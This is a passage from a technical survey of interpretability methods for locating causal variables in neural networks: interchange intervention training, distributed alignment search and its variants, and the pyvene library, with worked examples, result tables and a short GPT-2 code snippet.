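| p to first neuron | 0.45 | 0.5012 | the source run |
| q to second neuron | 0.5 | 0.5512 | the base run |
| first neuron to output | 1 | 1.0231 | the output step |
| second neuron to output | 1 | 1.0256 | the output step |
| bias | −1 | −0.9488 | the output step |

This network is too small for any weight to receive two corrections. The same swap now gives an output of 0.13, and the highest output among swaps that should give "false" is −0.28. All 32 swaps match the causal model, so IIA is 100 percent and the causal model is an abstraction of the network. But the logistic function turns 0.13 into a probability of only 53 percent for "true", so the loss is still well above zero. The weights of 0.05 haven't changed, so the first neuron still carries a trace of q, though it no longer determines any answer.

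### The first three experiments

The original study tested IIT on three tasks whose test inputs differ systematically from the training inputs. It compared IIT with two other ways of using the same causal model. In multi-task training, a classifier predicts the variable from the aligned location, and training can change the network to make this prediction easier. This puts the information at that location but doesn't make the network use it. Data augmentation swaps parts of the inputs instead of activations, and the causal model labels the new examples.

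The first task, MNIST-PVR, shows four handwritten digits in a square. The top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer, with 0 to 3 meaning the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The training set never has 1, 2 or 3 at the top right and excludes other digits from the two bottom positions. The test depends on these missing combinations. The causal model has one variable for each digit's value, and the researchers aligned each variable with a quarter of an early layer in the image network ResNet18.

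| Training | Test accuracy | IIA on training data | IIA on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0% | 89.4% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.0% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
| IIT without typed variables | 0.09% | 99.5% | 16.9% |

The last row involves a further assumption. All four variables hold a digit, so the researchers treated them as the same type and also copied between positions, for example from the bottom left of one image to the top right of another. Without these swaps, the network never encountered a 3 at the top right, because the source images came from the same restricted training set. Solving the task therefore depended on the knowledge that a digit means the same thing in every position. Data augmentation based on the same knowledge came within about three points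 of IIT.

The table also shows that a high IIA on familiar data can mean little. Standard training reached 88.8 percent without using the causal model, probably because this kind of network keeps information from each part of an image in the corresponding part of its early layers.

In the second task, ReaSCAN, an agent on a grid receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle", and the network must output the exact sequence of actions. The causal model computes the target's size, color and shape, then its position, and then its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. There were four tests:

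- **Novel color:** yellow squares, after training on yellow circles and red squares.
- **Novel size:** small cylinders, after training on big cylinders and small squares.
- **Novel direction:** targets to the south-west of the agent.
- **Novel length:** sequences of 11 to 13 actions, after training on at most 10.

| Exact sequences | Color | Size | Direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0% | 5.7% |
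| Multi-task | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| IIT | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

The combination did best on every test, but its IIA was only 11.8 percent on new directions and 8.5 percent on new lengths, so it had not learned to apply the causal model to those cases.

The third task was MQNLI, the dataset with several quantifiers per sentence. The group's 2021 analysis had found that BERT computed some of the relations between phrases, but only for part of the data. The researchers trained BERT to store one of these relations, the one between phrases like "happily eats some stale bread" and "eats some bread", at the position of the first sentence's verb. When the relation was stored in layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA were close to 100 percent.

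Data augmentation also made BERT's answers almost perfect, but the augmented network's IIA was very low. This is the study's clearest case of two networks that behave alike but differ internally. The low score applies only to the locations the researchers tested, so the augmented network may have computed the same relation elsewhere.

### What researchers must know beforehand

IIT requires a causal model of the task and a location in the network for each variable. A badly chosen location is usually easy to notice because training fails or the network generalizes poorly. On MNIST-PVR, each variable had to be placed directly above its own digit, and layers near the output didn't work. On MQNLI, using the first few layers of BERT gave lower accuracy, perhaps because the network had not yet combined the words of the phrase. On ReaSCAN, results depended substantially on the choice of locations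 and on how the researchers paired the inputs.

A wrong causal model is harder to notice when a network is trained to follow it. If the model gives wrong answers, training towards it conflicts with the ordinary loss, but a network may be able to learn any algorithm that gives the right ones. BERT, for example, might reach a high IIA on MoNLI whether it was trained to follow INFER or the rival program that deals with negation first. A high score after IIT therefore shows that the training worked, but it isn't evidence that networks solve the task this way without such training.

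In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) contrasts IIT with a method that needs no causal model. A system disables or replaces parts of its own network, observes the results and learns to predict the effects of changes it hasn't tried. It learned to recognize parts that could stand in for each other, but didn't reliably recognize parts that work only in combination. The method produces predictions about which components matter, not an algorithm that a person could read.

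### Another network as the causal model

A network is a causal model, so another network can be trained to follow it. In distillation, a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher, normally by matching its outputs and some of its activations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, added an IIT loss that trains the student to give the same output as the teacher after the same swap in both networks. The teacher was 12-layer BERT, and the students had 3 or 6 layers.

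For the six-layer student, perplexity, a measure of error in predicting missing words, fell from 15.7 to 13.6. The average score on GLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 75.8 to 76.7, and the share of exact answers on SQuAD, a question-answering test, rose from 70.2 to 72.0 percent. Perplexity was lowest when every student layer had a counterpart in the teacher. With an additional loss term, the student reached 77.1 on GLUE, which is 97 percent of the score of DistilBERT, a published model trained on 33 times as much data. But ordinary distillation on the same small dataset already reached 95 percent, so the swaps account for little of the student's ability to approach DistilBERT's score with less data. The swaps also don't make the student interpretable, because the causal model it follows is another network that nobody has explained.

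The group's causal proxy models, which imitate a black-box model to explain it, use a related form of training. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) also uses a related form, in a system that explains in English why a classifier put an image and its text in a certain category, such as why it judged a meme offensive. The classifier stays fixed. A language model receives the classifier's internal representation and writes an explanation, and a copy of the classifier's final layers must recover the original decision from the language model's output. An IIT loss trains the copy to respond to swaps as the original does.

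Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that this makes the explainer a causal abstraction of the classifier. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the English text. The copy receives the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, summed over the whole explanation, and these scores can carry information that the text doesn't express. It takes a separate test to find out whether the text gives the classifier's real reason.

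### Characters inside words

Language models usually process words or pieces of words, so they have no direct access to the letters. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, used IIT to teach the letters to T5-small, a Google language model. For the task of reversing a string, the causal model has one variable per character, and each variable corresponds to 16 numbers in T5-small's first layer. Suppose the base is "abc" and the source is "def". Copying the source's first character over the base's third turns "abc" into "abd", so T5-small must output "dba". As on MNIST-PVR, copying between positions teaches the model to treat a letter as the same wherever it occurs.

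The gains were largest for word pieces that the model had not seen in training. Accuracy at unscrambling such words rose from 2.9 to 72.6 percent, and at reversing them from 0.3 to 28.0 percent. Part of this gain came from a step that only the IIT models could use, in which the researchers assembled each unfamiliar piece from the average representations of its letters. A model that reads individual characters reached 99 percent on the same reversal test without IIT. But T5 with IIT corrected more of the spelling errors that depend on the sentence, 46.6 percent against the character model's 33.7 percent. Huang and colleagues warn that IIT is likely to amplify any bias in the causal model.

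### Networks with known circuits

Researchers who develop methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, need networks whose circuits they already know. The tool Tracr can compile a program into a network, but most of the network's weights are zero, unlike those of trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks for *InterpBench* to follow 85 compiled programs and one circuit from the research literature.

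They found that ordinary IIT was not enough because it never intervenes on parts of the network that have no counterpart in the causal model, so those parts can still affect the output. Suppose the output is A + U₁ + U₂, where A is aligned with the variable that holds the answer, U₁ equals the input, and U₂ equals minus the input. Every swap at A gives the right result because U₁ and U₂ cancel out, but changing U₁ alone changes the output. Constructive abstraction permits this because it doesn't constrain neurons outside the clusters, but the effect of U₁ is a serious error if the claim is that A is the whole circuit.

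Strict IIT also swaps the unaligned parts and penalizes the network if its answer changes. In the networks the researchers tested, ordinary IIT left parts outside the circuit with large effects on the output, even though IIA was 100 percent. Strict IIT largely removed these effects, but parts outside the circuit still had some effect when the researchers set activations to zero, an intervention the training didn't include.

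Gupta and colleagues then used 16 of the networks to compare five circuit-finding methods. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others. These results may not hold for ordinary networks. Training to a perfect score seems to have left the networks with very small gradients, which puts some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each network is also small and performs only one task.

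*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a different kind of further training to concentrate a behavior's circuit, and measures the result with IIA. It tests this on how GPT-2 finishes sentences like "John gave a drink to" with the right name. For the step that suppresses the repeated name, IIA was 93 percent after this training and 64.5 percent in the unmodified model. For the final step, which copies the right name to the output, IIA was 99.5 percent in both models.

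### Predicting blood glucose

The first applications of IIT used puzzles and language tests. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) tried using it to predict blood glucose after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their causal model came from a simulator accepted by the US Food and Drug Administration. The simulator tracks 13 quantities, such as glucose in the stomach and insulin in the liver. The network had one module for each quantity, connected in the same way as the simulator's variables.

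The simulator contains feedback loops, which a causal model without loops can't represent once time is compressed into a single step, so Esponera and Cinà removed the terms that caused them. With this change, IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes, and its results varied less between runs. But the two methods' ranges overlapped, and there were too few runs for a statistical test.

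They also calculated the IIT loss for each module separately. The loss was highest for glucose in the blood and tissues and for glucose under the skin, so the network followed the simulator least well there. A single error figure for the whole network would not show this.

Both the causal model and the network's architecture affected the results. When the researchers added IIT using the original simulator, no architecture improved on every measure at every time. A network with unconnected modules predicted nearly the same glucose level for everyone, with or without IIT. The best network trained on the original simulator had a typical error of about 39 mg/dL at 120 minutes, compared with 35 for an earlier method, although the earlier study used fewer test patients.

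The IIT experiments used only simulated patients, so the results show how well a network can learn the simulator's model of glucose. The network would also learn any mistakes in that model.

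## Finding the subspace that carries a variable

Interchange intervention training changes a network's weights until a variable occupies the location a researcher has chosen. To explain an existing network, the researcher has to find where the variable already is, without changing the weights. In 2021 the Stanford group did this by swapping the whole vector for a word at one layer, which also moves any other variable stored in that vector. Swapping only some of the vector's neurons would be more precise, but there are more than 10⁹⁰ ways to choose 64 of the 768 neurons in one of BERT's vectors. There may also be no set of neurons that holds the variable by itself.

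### A swap that fails on neurons

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* illustrates this second problem with a variant of the earlier "p and q" network. The first neuron now computes 0.94p − 0.34q and the second computes 0.34p + 0.94q, which rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees. The network adds the two values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

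| p, q | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| true, false | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |

As before, we align V₁, which copies p, with the first neuron and V₂, which copies q, with the second. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. Copying V₁ from the source makes both variables true, so the causal model predicts "true". In the network, copying the first neuron changes it from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves the second at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.80 = −0.26, which means "false". The swap fails because a true p also adds 0.34 to the second neuron, which we did not copy.

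Now suppose we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before swapping. If h₁ and h₂ are the two neurons, the new coordinates are:

- Y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- Y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

These equal p and q. The base is at (0, 1) and the source at (1, 1), so copying Y₁ moves the base to (1, 1). Rotating forward again sets the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true", as the causal model predicts.

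Only 2 of the 32 possible swaps fail with the neurons, so a small sample could miss the problem. None fail with the rotated coordinates. Both tests use the same network and differ only in the axes we use to describe its activations.

### Distributed alignment search

In this example we knew the angle. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation when nobody knows it:

1. Choose a location in the network and the number of dimensions, k, to give the variable. Start with a random rotation.
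2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations at that location in both runs.
3. Rotate both sets of activations. Copy the first k coordinates from source to base, then rotate the result back.
4. Let the network compute its output from there. Compare it with the output of the high-level model after the matching swap.
5. Adjust the rotation to reduce the difference. Leave the network's weights and the high-level model unchanged.
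6. Repeat with new pairs of inputs.

If the hypothesis has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. The loss is the same as in interchange intervention training, but the gradient updates the rotation instead of the weights.

The swap in the third step has a compact formula. Let R be the k rows of the rotation that belong to the variable, and let h_b and h_s be the activations for the base and the source. The new activations are:

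h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

R h_s and R h_b are the variable's coordinates in the two runs, and Rᵀ converts the difference between them back into changes to the neurons. In the "p and q" network, R is (0.94, 0.34). The coordinate is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, so the formula adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base's neurons. The formula changes nothing at right angles to the k chosen directions, so DAS can change one variable without changing another that uses the same neurons.

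### The first results, on equality and MoNLI

In the first experiment, Geiger, Wu and their co-authors trained a small network with three hidden layers to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, continuing until it made no mistakes. They then tested several hypotheses about its intermediate variables. For comparison, they searched for the best alignment among groups of neighboring neurons, and converted the learned rotation into the nearest assignment of whole neurons.

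The second experiment used BERT, fine-tuned on the MoNLI dataset until it too reached perfect accuracy. The researchers looked only at the vector for the marker at the start of the input, which BERT uses to classify the sentences, because a rotation of all the words' vectors together would have been too large to learn.

| Task | Variables that DAS looked for | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | whether each of the two pairs matches | 100% |
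| Equality | whether the first pair matches | 99% |
| Equality | which object comes first | 55% |
| Equality | which object comes first, within the subspace for the first pair's relation | 51% |
| MoNLI | negation and *lexrel*, the relation between the nouns | 100% |
| MoNLI | *lexrel* alone | 100% |
| MoNLI | which word one of the nouns is | 96% |
| MoNLI | which word one of the nouns is, within the *lexrel* subspace | 98% |

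On the equality task, the search over neighboring neurons reached only 60 percent, and the nearest assignment of whole neurons reached 73 percent. Chance would give about 50 percent. The perfect score came from the first layer of a 16-neuron network, with 8 dimensions for each relation, so the two subspaces together filled the layer. With two dimensions for each relation, the score was still 97 percent.

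The rows about individual objects and words come from a further test. After finding a subspace, the researchers kept its rotation fixed and learned a second rotation inside it, to see whether the variable was made of simpler parts. The equality relation didn't break down into the identities of the objects, so the network seems to store the relation itself. The *lexrel* subspace did break down, almost perfectly, into the identities of the two nouns. BERT apparently stored both words there and computed their relation later. The program INFER remains accurate as a coarse description, but 100 percent IIA was not evidence that BERT had already computed *lexrel* at that point.

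These scores are all the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs DAS used to learn the rotation, so they don't show how well the alignments work on new pairs. The study also gives no usable comparison with neuron search on MoNLI, because that row of its results repeats the numbers for equality. DAS can also raise the IIA of an untrained network if the network is wide enough, which is another reason for caution.

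### Learning the number of dimensions

In DAS, the researcher chooses k. A large language model can have 4,096 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, so trying every k would mean learning 4,096 rotations at every location. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation.

The difficulty is that k is a whole number, so it has no gradient. Boundless DAS replaces it with boundaries that can lie anywhere along the list of rotated coordinates. If a variable's block runs from boundary b₁ to boundary b₂, then coordinate i gets the weight:

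m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The new value of the coordinate is m_i times the source's value plus (1 − m_i) times the base's. The weights m_i form the mask, and the number β, which shrinks during training, controls how sharp the mask's edges are.

Suppose the block starts at 0 and its upper boundary is 100. With β = 10, coordinate 90 takes about 73 percent of its value from the source and coordinate 110 takes about 27 percent. Because coordinates near the boundary are partly swapped, the gradient shows whether moving the boundary would improve the match. With β = 1, coordinate 90 is almost entirely swapped and coordinate 110 hardly at all. For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary subspace.

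### Price tags and Alpaca

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. The researchers compared four hypotheses, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

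| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself | 72% | about 60% |

The model's errors limit how high IIA can go, so Wu and colleagues compared these scores with the model's accuracy on the task. The scores for both boundary-check hypotheses matched that accuracy, and the scores for the other two were well below it. The checks were easiest to find at layer 10, a token or two after the price, and in later layers at the final token. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions.

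The alignment also worked on inputs it was not trained on. A rotation learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 94 percent on that range and 95 percent on the range 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The two-check alignment still scored 83 percent when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". A subspace that only pushed the model towards the word "Yes" would probably have failed this last test.

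The two checks are a good but incomplete account of what Alpaca does. Even when the researchers kept only inputs that Alpaca answered correctly, the score for the checks rose only from 86 to 88 percent, so about one swap in eight still failed. The comparison with the rivals is also less decisive than it looks, because the search could have missed the midpoint and the range. These depend only on the instruction, so Alpaca could have stored them before it reached the price. The search covered only the price and the tokens after it, plus one control token just before the price.

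### Automating the choice of token

Researchers still have to run Boundless DAS separately at each layer and token. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace within a given layer. This network takes a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and the studied model's activations on the base and source inputs. It scores every pair of base and source tokens and swaps at the highest-scoring pairs. It defines the subspace by producing a vector v and reflecting a shared set of directions across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. One trained network can therefore handle many concepts, each with its own subspace.

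Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B with RAVEL, a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity. If the prompt asks for Albert Einstein's field and the source is about Marie Curie, swapping in Curie's field should change "physics" to "chemistry", but swapping in her birth year should leave "physics" unchanged. The score is the average success rate on these two kinds of swap. The baseline, a form of DAS trained on several attributes at once, always swapped at the last token of the entity's name.

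| Method | Average score on RAVEL |
|---|---|
| DAS at a fixed token | 76.0% |
| HyperDAS, one network for all entity types | 80.7% |
| HyperDAS, one network per entity type | 84.7% |
| The same, but treating base and source alike | 76.9% |

With one HyperDAS network per entity type, scores rose by 19 points for verbs and 15 for cities, but by less than a point for Nobel laureates. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation as training the baseline for the same attribute, but for all 23 attributes together it needed less memory, 68 gigabytes compared with 110.

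The last row of the table is a reason to doubt that the extra accuracy comes from finding the concept's true location. If a token holds a city's country, researchers should be able to both read and change the country at that token. When HyperDAS was not required to read and write at the same position, it usually read the attribute from the last token of a city's name and wrote it to the second-last. Adding that requirement removed most of its advantage. Sun and colleagues took other precautions, such as hiding from the second network which attribute the base prompt asks about, because that network could otherwise learn to intervene only when the answer should change.

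### Finding the layer by matching effects

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) searches for locations without learning a rotation at each one. Using one set of input pairs, it records how swapping each high-level variable changes the high-level model's output, and how swapping each candidate part of the network changes the network's output. If a part plays the role of a variable, the two records should look alike.

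PLOT matches them using optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving a quantity from one set of places to another over the smallest total distance. It uses the squared distance between two records, so most of a variable's weight goes to parts with similar effects. The researchers then use separate pairs to decide how many of these parts to change and how strongly. They can also find the layer first and then search only within it, using either PLOT or DAS.

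| Task | Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | PLOT on single neurons | 99.3% | 4 seconds |
| Equality | Full DAS search | 99.7% | 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT in two stages | 93.6% | 20 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT, then DAS | 99.1% | 15 seconds |
| Binary addition | Full DAS search | 99.1% | 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice | PLOT in two stages | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
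| Multiple choice | PLOT, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| Multiple choice | Full DAS search | 89.6% | 510 minutes |

The first two tasks used tiny networks. The third used Google's Gemma-2-2B, which had to find the right answer among four options and give its letter. Chang and colleagues aligned one variable with the position of the right answer and another with its letter. For the letter, PLOT followed by DAS matched the full search's accuracy of about 87 percent. For the position, accuracy fell from 92 percent with the full search to 88 percent with PLOT and DAS. PLOT is therefore most useful for deciding where to run DAS. By itself, it was slower on multiple choice than a simpler method that learns which principal components to swap and scored 85.7 percent in 15 minutes.

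On the equality task, Chang and colleagues got almost perfect scores from individual neurons, without any rotation, using a network similar to the one in the 2023 comparison. Their method could combine neurons from anywhere and change each by a different amount. The 2023 search tried only neighboring neurons, so its low score of 60 percent may be partly due to a weak search. Rotations are still necessary in cases like the "p and q" network, and on binary addition DAS clearly did better than PLOT alone.

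### Variables that no rotation can isolate

A rotation can only find variables that occupy their own directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks where rotation fails. They trained recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. They then tried to change the symbol at one position by editing that vector.

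| Size of the memory vector | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one subspace per position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| DAS, one subspace per pair of neighboring positions | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Edit based on size | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks solved the task at least 95 percent of the time, yet DAS found nothing in them. They stored the position of a symbol in the size of its vector rather than the direction. A decimal number similarly stores several digits in one quantity at different scales. To change the second digit of 3.52 from 5 to 7, we add 0.2, which is the difference between the digits times the scale of that position. The researchers edited the networks in the same way. They learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then added the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, multiplied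 by the scale for that position.

Csordás and colleagues also ran DAS on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output as input, and it succeeded. So DAS seems to have failed on the first networks because of how they store the sequence, not because their vectors are small. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) compares the same two kinds of code for the order of sounds in speech.

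It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Goodfire argued in 2026 that many concepts lie along curves. This isn't necessarily a problem for DAS, because a flat subspace of several dimensions can contain a curve, and DAS swaps the whole subspace.

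Non-linear versions of DAS sometimes score higher than ordinary DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods from one team. On Llama-3.1-8B, both raised the average IIA across layers for the country of a city from 58 to 70 percent. For the carry in two-digit addition, the simpler method scored 53 percent and ordinary DAS 54. The more complex method used its extra layers only during training, so it may just have found a better linear map. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible map can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes uninformative if there is no limit on the map.

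### Choices left to the user

Anyone who runs DAS still has to choose a layer, a token, a number of dimensions and a set of training pairs. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), a study of how language models represent metaphor, first swaps whole vectors to find the token with the most effect, which is the full stop at the end of the sentence. It then runs DAS on that token, at the layer with the highest IIA. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead trains DAS at every layer and every position of its sentence templates, and limits the compute by training for only 100 steps, with four examples at a time. The first approach takes less compute, but it can miss a variable that affects the output only in combination with others.

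Choosing the number of dimensions involves a similar trade-off, because DAS misses part of the variable if there are too few and the swap copies other variables, or even the whole vector, if there are too many. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares layers using four dimensions and 200 training steps, then compares other sizes at a single layer. It uses held-out examples to decide which version of the subspace to keep. Boundless DAS chooses the number of dimensions automatically, but that number isn't always small. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the subspaces it selected for the carry in addition took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, far more than the subspaces for the checks in Alpaca.

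Different layers and subspace sizes can also work equally well. In one of the multiple-choice runs by Chang and colleagues, the full DAS search placed the answer's letter in 512 dimensions of layer 20, while PLOT followed by DAS placed it in 128 dimensions of layer 24. The two methods had almost the same average accuracy for the letter. A high IIA therefore doesn't show that a location is the only one that carries the variable. In this case, the model may copy the letter from layer to layer.

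The training pairs determine which other variables DAS could find instead of the intended one. The study of carrying uses pairs of four-digit problems that differ in whether a 1 carries into a given column, either the tens or the hundreds. The previous digit of the answer is the same in both problems, so DAS can't succeed by swapping that digit instead of the carry. The carry out of the column also stays the same, so only one digit of the answer should change.

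The metaphor study is more exposed to this kind of mistake. It trains DAS to switch the model's answer between "metaphor" and "literal", so a subspace that holds only the upcoming answer would do just as well as one that represents metaphor. A second question with a different answer format could help distinguish the two, as the switch from "Yes" to "True" did for Alpaca.

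## Running interventions with the pyvene library

Plain swaps, interchange intervention training and distributed alignment search (DAS) all replace some of a network's activations partway through a run. The Stanford group released its first tool for this, antra, with its 2021 paper. The code for that paper's experiments represented both the causal models and the networks as computation graphs, so each new network had to be described as one.

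The group's current tool, pyvene, works directly on existing networks written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *pyvene* that researchers had been writing new code for each project, and that this code was hard to extend and share. Their examples include the group's own 2023 DAS code.

PyTorch lets programmers attach a hook to any part of a network. A hook is a function that runs whenever that part computes something, and it can read or change the result. A pyvene user describes the intervention, and the library creates the hooks for it.

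### Describing an intervention

This code copies an activation from a sentence about Italy into a sentence about Spain:

```python
import pyvene as pv

_, tokenizer, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()
swap = pv.IntervenableModel({
    "layer": 8,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention,
}, model=gpt2)

spain = tokenizer("The capital of Spain is", return_tensors="pt")
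italy = tokenizer("The capital of Italy is", return_tensors="pt")
_, result = swap(spain, [italy], {"sources->base": 3})
```

The description is the part in curly brackets after `IntervenableModel`. Its entries mean:

- `layer`: the layer to change. Counting starts at 0, so 8 is the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers.
- `component`: the part of the layer. `block_output` is the output of the whole layer, and other names refer to the attention step, a single attention head or the feed-forward network (MLP).
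- `intervention_type`: the operation. `VanillaIntervention` is a plain swap.

The last line supplies the base input, the source input and the token position. The optional `subspaces` argument limits the swap to certain activations, such as numbers 10 to 12 of the 768 at that position.

Positions also count from 0, so position 3 is "Spain" in the base and "Italy" in the source. Wu (2024) calls it the third token in several code comments in *Introduction to pyvene*, but it is the fourth. A user who changed the position to 2 to match the comments would swap the activations at "of". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so those activations are identical in both runs and the swap would change nothing. The code would run without an error, and the user might conclude that layer 8 doesn't matter.

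A missing entry can also go unnoticed. If the description gives only the type of intervention, pyvene applies it to the output of layer 0.

Because the description is data rather than code, users can save it, reload it and share it on Hugging Face, a website for publishing models. In one of Wu's examples, the intervention adds fixed vectors inside Llama-2-7B-chat to make its answers more truthful. When the prompt asks for a cure for insomnia that always works, the unaltered model's answer begins with a description of insomnia, while the altered model's answer begins with an explanation that no single cure works for everyone. Users can share the vectors in a file of about 0.14 megabytes instead of uploading another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

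A saved swap is less complete because the file doesn't include the source inputs. Wu suggests publishing the inputs separately as a dataset. Users can also write their own Python function as the intervention, but they can save and load only the supported types.

### Using several sources

Testing some hypotheses requires several swaps at once. In parallel mode, pyvene copies activations from several sources into the same base run. In the network that adds three digits, we could use (1, 2, 3) as the base and take L₁ from (4, 5, 6) and L₂ from (7, 8, 9). If L₁ holds the sum of the first two digits and L₂ holds the third, the output should be (4 + 5) + 9 = 18.

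In serial mode, pyvene swaps an activation from one source run into a second source run, lets the second run recompute, and then copies a later activation from it into the base run. This can test a claim about a chain of steps, because the later activation has to respond to the first swap.

Wu demonstrates both modes on GPT-2 with the base "The capital of Spain is" and the sources "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". The parallel version copies the activations at "language" and "Italy" into the base at layer 3. The serial version copies the activation at "language" into the second source at layer 3, then copies the resulting activation at "is" into the base at layer 10.

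If GPT-2 combines the two ideas, it should continue with "Italian". The word ranked fourth in both cases, behind "the", "a" and "not", with probabilities of 3.4 and 3.6 percent. Wu doesn't give the probability of "Italian" without the swaps, so the examples illustrate the two modes but are poor evidence of whether GPT-2 combines the ideas.

Pyvene can also intervene at a single time step of a recurrent network. The network uses the same component at every step, so an ordinary hook would change all the steps. Pyvene's hooks count the steps and act only at the chosen one. They can similarly intervene on a particular word while a language model is generating text.

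### Collecting activations and training interventions

`CollectIntervention` records activations without changing them, usually to train a probe. It can also be combined with a swap. For example, a researcher can swap activations at layer 8 and record the resulting activations at layer 10 to see how the change spreads.

Wu and colleagues used collection and DAS to look for gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. The prompts had the form "John walked because", and the model always continued with the right pronoun. Probes could predict the pronoun with 100 percent accuracy from almost every layer and position. DAS, limited to one dimension, found far fewer places where a swap changed the pronoun as expected. Probes were also much less selective than swaps in the group's BERT studies.

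For DAS, the intervention has learnable parameters. `RotatedSpaceIntervention` learns a full rotation, `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention` learns only the directions to swap, and `BoundlessRotatedSpaceIntervention` also learns how many directions to swap. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.interventions* also includes masks that select individual neurons, and interventions that swap features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

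If a user turns the model's gradients off, training changes only the rotation, as in DAS. With the gradients on, the same setup also trains the network's weights, as interchange intervention training requires.

### From a loaded model to an IIA

Wu (2023), in *Boundless DAS*, reproduces part of the price-tag study on Alpaca. It tests only the hypothesis that the model checks the price against the lower bound. The experiment has six steps:

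1. Load the model and check that it can do the task. It answered 92 percent of 5,000 prompts correctly.
2. Generate 10,000 pairs of base and source prompts, each with the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the swap. Use 8,000 for training and set aside 1,000 for the final test.
3. Describe the intervention, here a Boundless DAS rotation of the output of layer 15. Each run will swap at position 80.
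4. Freeze the model. The intervention still has 16,777,218 parameters to learn, nearly all of them in a 4,096-by-4,096 rotation matrix.
5. Train the rotation so that the model's outputs after a swap match the predicted answers. A penalty keeps the subspace small. Three passes through the data took 23 minutes on one graphics processor.
6. Run the test pairs and count the matches. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 96 percent.

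The last step in the code is an ordinary accuracy calculation. It measures IIA only because the user generates the correct answers from the hypothesis, and pyvene cannot check whether the user did this correctly.

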